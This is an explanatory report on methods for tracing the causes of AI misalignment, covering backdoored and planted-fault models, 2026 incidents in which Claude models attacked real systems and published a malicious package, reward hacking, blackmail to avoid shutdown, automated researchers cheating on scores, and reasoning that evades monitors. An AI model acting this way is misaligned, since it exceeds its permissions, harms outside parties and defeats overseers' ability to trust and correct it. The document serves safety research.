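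Despite these problems, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 paper listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, used the method to find training examples that contribute to a given output of a language model. These examples are candidate causes for an investigator to test, and plausible candidates can fail the test. For example, the human-written documents that Vetter and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment did not reliably cause it.

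### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Looking inside the model can also narrow the search for a cause. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its effort away from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards nearer-term safety work, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

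If a behaviour appeared during fine-tuning, researchers can compare the model before and after. Anthropic likens this to the tools programmers use to review an update, which show only the lines that changed. Neurons suit this comparison because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so each neuron in the new model has an obvious counterpart in the old one. Features from two separately trained autoencoders would first have to be matched with each other.

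Shone and Dunlap studied several open models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to have a known fault, comparing each neuron with its earlier version. Some models had backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Others had emergent misalignment, or had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, in which one model's outputs pass on a trait without mentioning it. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap used it to build methods that find such behaviour from the weights. They report that auditors can use neurons to help discover what fine-tuning has hidden.

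They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. This agrees with the evidence from GPT-4o, which had features for morally dubious characters before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice. Descriptions of the original model's neurons therefore remain useful after fine-tuning. But if bad medical advice, insecure code and villains' dialogue can all strengthen the same existing neurons, an investigator can't tell from a change in those neurons which of the three was in the data.

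Faults planted on purpose may be easier to find than accidental ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removes most of them. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning might also miss a fault that came from pretraining, because both versions would have it.

### Translating activations into words

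Each neuron or autoencoder feature needs a label before anyone can interpret it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to skip that step by training a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

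$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Always outputting the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The first copy wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers began by training both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly worsened the reconstructions, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

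The method helped trace one odd failure to a likely source in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and well before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. Such data would train a model to infer the user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

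The researchers formed their hypothesis before they found the data, which makes the match more convincing than a resemblance that someone notices afterwards. Retraining without the faulty pairs would show whether those pairs caused the failure.

Editing the description of an activation can test whether it captures something the model uses. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at that token. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and adding a random vector had a smaller effect. A similar edit, which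 changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. The claims an investigator most wants to rely on are about what the model believes or intends, and the researchers have no such check for those.

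### Finding a planted fault

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions would help an AI agent investigate a fault whose cause was known. The faulty model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku made by other researchers. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models used in training. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

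The investigating agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. Agents with natural language autoencoders but no access to training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

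Although 13% is a clear improvement on 3%, the agent still failed about six times out of seven. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about three times in four at 13%, compared with about one time in four at 3%. The developer would then need some other way to recognise the right answer among ten conflicting reports. Spotting odd behaviour is easier than explaining it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent designed to probe models through hundreds of conversations found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted.

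Unexpectedly, agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all of the training data. The second group tended to assume that the fault came from later training and looked mainly there, while the first group often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The autoencoder helped agents that could search all the data, but gave no further benefit to those with only the pretraining text.

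Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected those habits. In earlier work, they had helped only when researchers trained them on data that included the Oxford documents, so they may have been mainly a complicated way to search that data.

The natural language autoencoder was not trained on the documents, but it began as a copy of the faulty model, which was. When one of its descriptions mentioned the Oxford study, the information could therefore have come from its own weights rather than the activation. This matters for working out what the model was computing at that token, but may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead. The results depended on the layer too, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The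 grading may also have helped the method somewhat, because the researchers had added a clause giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to investigate faults that nobody had planted. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

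Anthropic published an assessment that September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the investigators showed the outputs of its tools to fresh copies of the model one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded in about 1% of its steps that the system was real. The investigators call this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

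They looked for causes in the situation by editing the transcript at a chosen point and letting the model continue from there. For Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, the edits gave a fairly clear answer:

| Information added to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
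| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. Mythos 5's behaviour was harder to explain. When stronger signs of a real system appeared just before it committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

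The model's own earlier actions seemed to make it more likely to continue. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing in the transcript, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. These experiments show what influenced the model in that situation, but not what in its training made it respond that way. Natural language autoencoders added only weak evidence that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state, and the investigators put more trust in its written reasoning and its answers to questions.

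### What the investigation found in training

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but milder forms occurred during reinforcement learning, for example when a model argued that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. A classifier flagged these milder forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in the run, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because a website was simulated, which was closer to its behaviour in the incident. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks in which the intended solution was sometimes unavailable. This behaviour also became rarer during training, though it was more common than in most other recent models.

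Anthropic concluded that its training tasks did not obviously encourage biased reasoning. The falling rates are evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model earned more and more reward for it, but they don't rule out the training data as a cause. In a run of ten million episodes, 0.025% would still be 2,500 episodes, and some of them may have earned a reward. The model could also have learned a broader habit, such as finishing the task by any means, that leads to biased reasoning only in unusual situations. Anthropic is unsure how the mild forms relate to the severe one.

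Retraining gave a firmer result. Anthropic had a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, and compared two continuations of it. One was the released model. The other trained on a broader set of alignment tasks, in which, for example, the goal is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. An automated grader then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 for the best behaviour to 10 for the worst:

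| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | about 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | about 4.1 | 4 |
| Continuation with more alignment tasks | about 2.8 | 2 |

This is good evidence that the extra tasks reduce biased reasoning. But the shared checkpoint already had the worst score, so the problem existed before the two continuations split. The lack of alignment tasks helps explain why so much of the problem remained, but not where it came from.

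Anthropic had trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks, then released a version without them. It suspected that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the second version more usable. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation the company had seen between runs. The second version also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The original comparison could not have established this, because the versions differed in two ways and the gap in test results was small.

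Another experiment tested whether opportunities to cheat in training could produce behaviour like that in the incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning tasks that earlier models had cheated on or reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the new model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. One simulation imitated an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, never did.

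So cheating in training can be enough to produce such attacks, but this doesn't establish that it caused the PyPI incident. The results for Mythos 5 don't closely match those for the deliberately trained model. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, yet it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulation modelled on its own incident. Anthropic suspects that cheating contributed to the incidents but doesn't believe it was the only cause. Anthropic has not explained why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the models before and after it, and has studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

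### What each method can prove

An investigator can treat these methods as successive filters, because the cheaper ones can suggest what to test with the expensive ones:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the data or ranking examples by influence | A link between the output and certain examples | Whether the model would have failed without them |
| Comparing neurons or describing activations | A candidate mechanism inside the model | Whether the model depends on it, and which data created it |
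| Editing activations or the prompt | That the behaviour depends on what changed | Why training made the model respond that way |
| Adding suspected data to a clean model | That the data can cause the failure | Whether they caused it in the original model |
| Retraining without the suspected data | That the failure depended on the data in that training run | Whether the same data would matter under a different recipe |

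By this measure, the evidence about the Russian answers combines a candidate mechanism with matching data, and the experiment with 80 tasks shows that cheating can cause attacks. For Mythos 5's biased reasoning, Anthropic confirmed by retraining that a particular addition reduces it. Confirming the original cause would require going back to before the shared checkpoint, removing a suspected cause and retraining from there, but the investigation did not identify one specific enough to remove.

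## Whether shaping the data and objective can replace reading the network

Anthropic's extra alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5, although the investigators never found the cause. If developers can repair a model without knowing why it failed, they may not need to read the network. They could instead choose better data and rewards, test the result, and repeat until the model behaves well.

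### The dispute over testing

One argument for relying on tests is that they directly measure behaviour, which is what matters. A lower rate of harmful answers is an improvement whatever the mechanism, whereas an explanation of the mechanism can fit every observation and still be wrong. Shaping the data has also had some success. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced a model's bad choices by adding examples of well-behaved AI to pretraining, without examining the model's neurons. Even *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the training data as the upper limit on what a model can do.

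Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that full understanding may also be out of reach. A complete account of even one prediction by a large model would cover far more neurons than a person can keep in mind. An AI system might manage it, but developers would then have to trust its account.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the opposing case. He argues that people can trick a model into revealing dangerous information in a huge number of ways, and testers only learn that a jailbreak exists when they find it. If developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He adds that because models are opaque, nobody can fully set limits on their behaviour, which keeps them out of uses such as high-stakes finance, where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

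Testing can miss rare failures. At 95% confidence, a model that passes all of 3,000 varied tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion conversations. Even this estimate assumes that people use the model in the same ways as the testers.

Tests also become less informative if a model can recognise them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found that training on a widely used preference dataset made a model better at naming the benchmark a question came from. A model that recognises a test can behave differently on it, though it won't necessarily do so.

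In fictional dilemmas, AI models from across the industry sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that after Claude 4 it clearly needed to improve its safety training, but it did not know what caused the failures or which changes would work beyond the scenarios where it had already found them. It has since revised the training substantially.

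If developers could predict the effects of their training data, they would depend less on testing to catch every failure. Several groups tried to make such predictions in 2026.

### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues turned the link they found between a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour on its training subject and on new subjects into a formula, which is a straight line after a change of scale:

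$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope $\beta$ measures how readily the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 98% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 78% of the time with a slope of 0.63 and 59% with a slope of 0.37.

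The line fitted well for all 14 pairs of subjects, with an R² of at least 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). A fairer test is to predict results for a model left out of the fit. On that test, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, one model had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

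Common ways of restraining training did little to stop the spread. In one 14-billion-parameter model, changing the weight decay moved the slope by at most 0.13, while training only the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28. For sycophancy, even the choice of layers made little difference, and models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the training subject.

This is useful evidence for those who rely on testing, because the prediction doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. But it does require a model already fine-tuned and tested on one subject, and a line fitted on other models. It estimates how far a known behaviour will spread, and can't predict that a dataset will cause a behaviour nobody has thought to measure.

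### Predicting how one value affects others

Developers often write down the values they want a model to have, but training on one value can change others. For example, training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before training on the value.

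They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. For 49 of these, they trained separate copies of four open models on each value, using preference pairs for some copies and written examples for others. They then put the models through 11,188 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values. If a model acted on some value with a score of $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, the effect on that value was

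$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \ \text{ for a rise}, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \ \text{ for a fall}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

To make a prediction, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a vector and assumed that training on one value would have the most positive effect on values with similar vectors. The simplest vectors came from the values' written descriptions. The best came from the model's activations, for instance from the average difference between its activations on answers that support a value and on answers that oppose it. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the effects. The last column converts it into the chance of correctly guessing which of two effects is larger, assuming bell-shaped distributions:

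| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation | Chance of ordering two effects correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.05 | 52% |
| The model's activations | 0.45 | 65% |
| Best possible with any similarity score | 0.89 | 86% |

No similarity score could reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

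Written descriptions were therefore nearly useless, which suggests that a model's behaviour is hard to predict from its specification. Comparing the text of example answers, which doesn't require looking inside the network, worked substantially better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as using activations.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation and tested whether the model still kept to them. Models trained on sets with more similar activation vectors were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions correlated with robustness at only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.43 could help a developer decide what to test first, but it is too low to replace the test.

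### Reading a dataset through the model

Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire predicted the effects of training on Dolci, a real preference dataset built by the developers of Olmo 3. It contains about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with one chosen and one rejected. Before training, the researchers ran both answers in each pair through a Llama model and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active. They grouped related features and predicted that training would strengthen the groups that were more active in the chosen answers.

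After training, they compared the features in the model's new answers with those in its old ones. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 for the whole dataset and 0.58 for effects specific to one kind of prompt. Many of these specific effects depended on only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they show how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar inputs, not new ones.

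Goodfire argues that this is better than asking a language model to read the data, because the model would have to guess what training will teach. The main results don't include that comparison, which would be a demanding test because a leading language model did well at spotting surprising side effects in the study by Ye and colleagues.

The method did find problems that nobody had been looking for:

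- Some chosen answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and training on Dolci made models refuse fewer harmful requests.
- The trained model praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Tests of general sycophancy barely changed, so they would have missed this.
- Asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model produced many more links, almost all of them invented.
- It wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers in one group of examples did the same, while the rejected ones politely declined.

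Finding these problems was easier than fixing them. One remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

The score $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose flattering answers receive 1 point too many. If $s$ is 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise, setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the error exactly. If $s$ also rises with kindness, the same penalty will make the model less kind.

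Bhalla and colleagues ran into this difficulty with formatting. When they suppressed one feature of style, such as bold text, the model usually used fewer emojis and tables too. The penalty worked better for safety. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. But the best interventions significantly reduced only one of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, inventing links, and did not eliminate it. Removing the strange fan fiction from Dolci did not stop the model from learning to write it, perhaps because an earlier stage of fine-tuning contained more of it.

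Goodfire is building these techniques into a commercial product, so independent replication would be valuable. The results support the company's claim that developers can debug data before training, but they are weaker support for the idea that shaping the data can replace reading the network, because the predictions came from features inside the network.

### Automated fixes for ten kinds of failure

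A developer has less need to predict the effect of a training change if trying it takes little time and compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 search for training fixes by trial and error. Five copies worked on each kind of failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with the others. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an earlier agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks by fine-tuning.

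Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each fix closed. Improving from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed, so a fix that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The rules banned benchmark data and answers from stronger models, and disqualified any fix that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

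Claude found fixes for all ten failures, and the researchers also applied each one to a larger model:

| Failure | Share of the gap closed | Size of the larger model relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
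| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times |

On a benchmark that Claude never saw, the top fix beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The fixes also helped on almost every failure in Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The Petri results are the stronger evidence, because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which fixes to test further. Fixes that Claude optimised on a single target benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of targets mattered as well.

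Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose fixes for seven of the failures. Claude's best fix beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a separate test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri provided both the target and the reported score, so this result is weaker evidence about behaviour outside the target test.

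Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An earlier Anthropic project, from April 2026, is a reason for caution because, according to The Decoder, its results disappeared in production. In that project, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers.

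A monitor confirmed that the automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In ten attempts, they built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the cheating attempts became a reported fix, but Chen and colleagues warn that an automated researcher more intent on scoring well could tamper with the evaluation or hide its failures. Developers who rely on test scores must therefore protect the tests from the system that is trying to raise those scores.

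Some of the fixes used the network's internals without explaining them. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Claude obtained cleaner answers by adjusting the model's activations as it wrote. This is a practical middle way between shaping the data and reading the network, because the developer needs a direction in the activations that changes behaviour but doesn't need to explain how the network uses it.

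### Traits that the data don't show

Choosing good data is harder if a harmful trait can pass through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student also acquired the preference. Misalignment could pass in the same way, and traits could also pass through computer code or written reasoning. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

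The mathematics shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\delta$. Let $J$ hold the slopes of the model's outputs on number prompts with respect to its weights. The change shifts the teacher's outputs on those prompts by about $J\delta$. If the student trains to match them by minimising squared error, its first step $\Delta$ is proportional to $J^\top J\delta$, so

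$$\Delta \cdot \delta \;\propto\; \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the trait has changed the teacher's numbers at all.

For example, a model might have two weights, $u$ and $v$, that both start at 0. Its preference for owls is $u$, and its answer to a number prompt is $u + v$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $u$ to 1, so its answer becomes 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to output 1. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to ½, so its preference for owls rises from 0 to ½ although its only training example was the number 1. A student that starts with $u$ at 0 and $v$ at 3 outputs 3 instead of 1, so training lowers both weights by 1 and its preference for owls falls to −1.

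The same number thus makes one student like owls more and the other like them less, so a developer could not tell from the data which will happen. The developer also has no suspicious example to remove, because the trait lies in slight statistical patterns that affect only a model with similar weights. Developers can check which model wrote the data, but avoiding related models would rule out 74% of the methods that Claude proposed for the ten failures. The training data in those methods included the target model's own outputs, so teacher and student started from the same weights.

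Researchers at Anthropic found in 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Reading the network may help where reading the data fails. Shone and Dunlap identified neurons behind subliminally learned traits by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues cite a proposal that a teacher's data encode a direction in activation space, which might let developers predict the transfer before training. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a finding that traits transfer more strongly when training changes an early layer, which resembles their own result for unsafe advice.

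### Why interpretability teams have narrowed their aims

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe how the Google DeepMind team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now works directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI goes well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and judges its progress by experiment.

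The linear probe that detected harmful requests better than the team's sparse autoencoders is an example of this approach. It was useful even though nobody could explain how the model recognised harm. Partial knowledge of a network can be enough for a particular task, which weakens the objection that full understanding is unattainable.

Anthropic's team turned to research that could help safety work within 18 months because it thinks the need for interpretability has become more urgent. Lindsey says one reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan a harmful act without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads only its text may detect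 the plan too late, so Anthropic wants monitors that read the model's activations.

Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its outputs may not reveal this. The team also hopes to predict how training will shape alignment, which would combine the two approaches by using the network's internals to choose its training data. It continues basic research on how models think and generalise.
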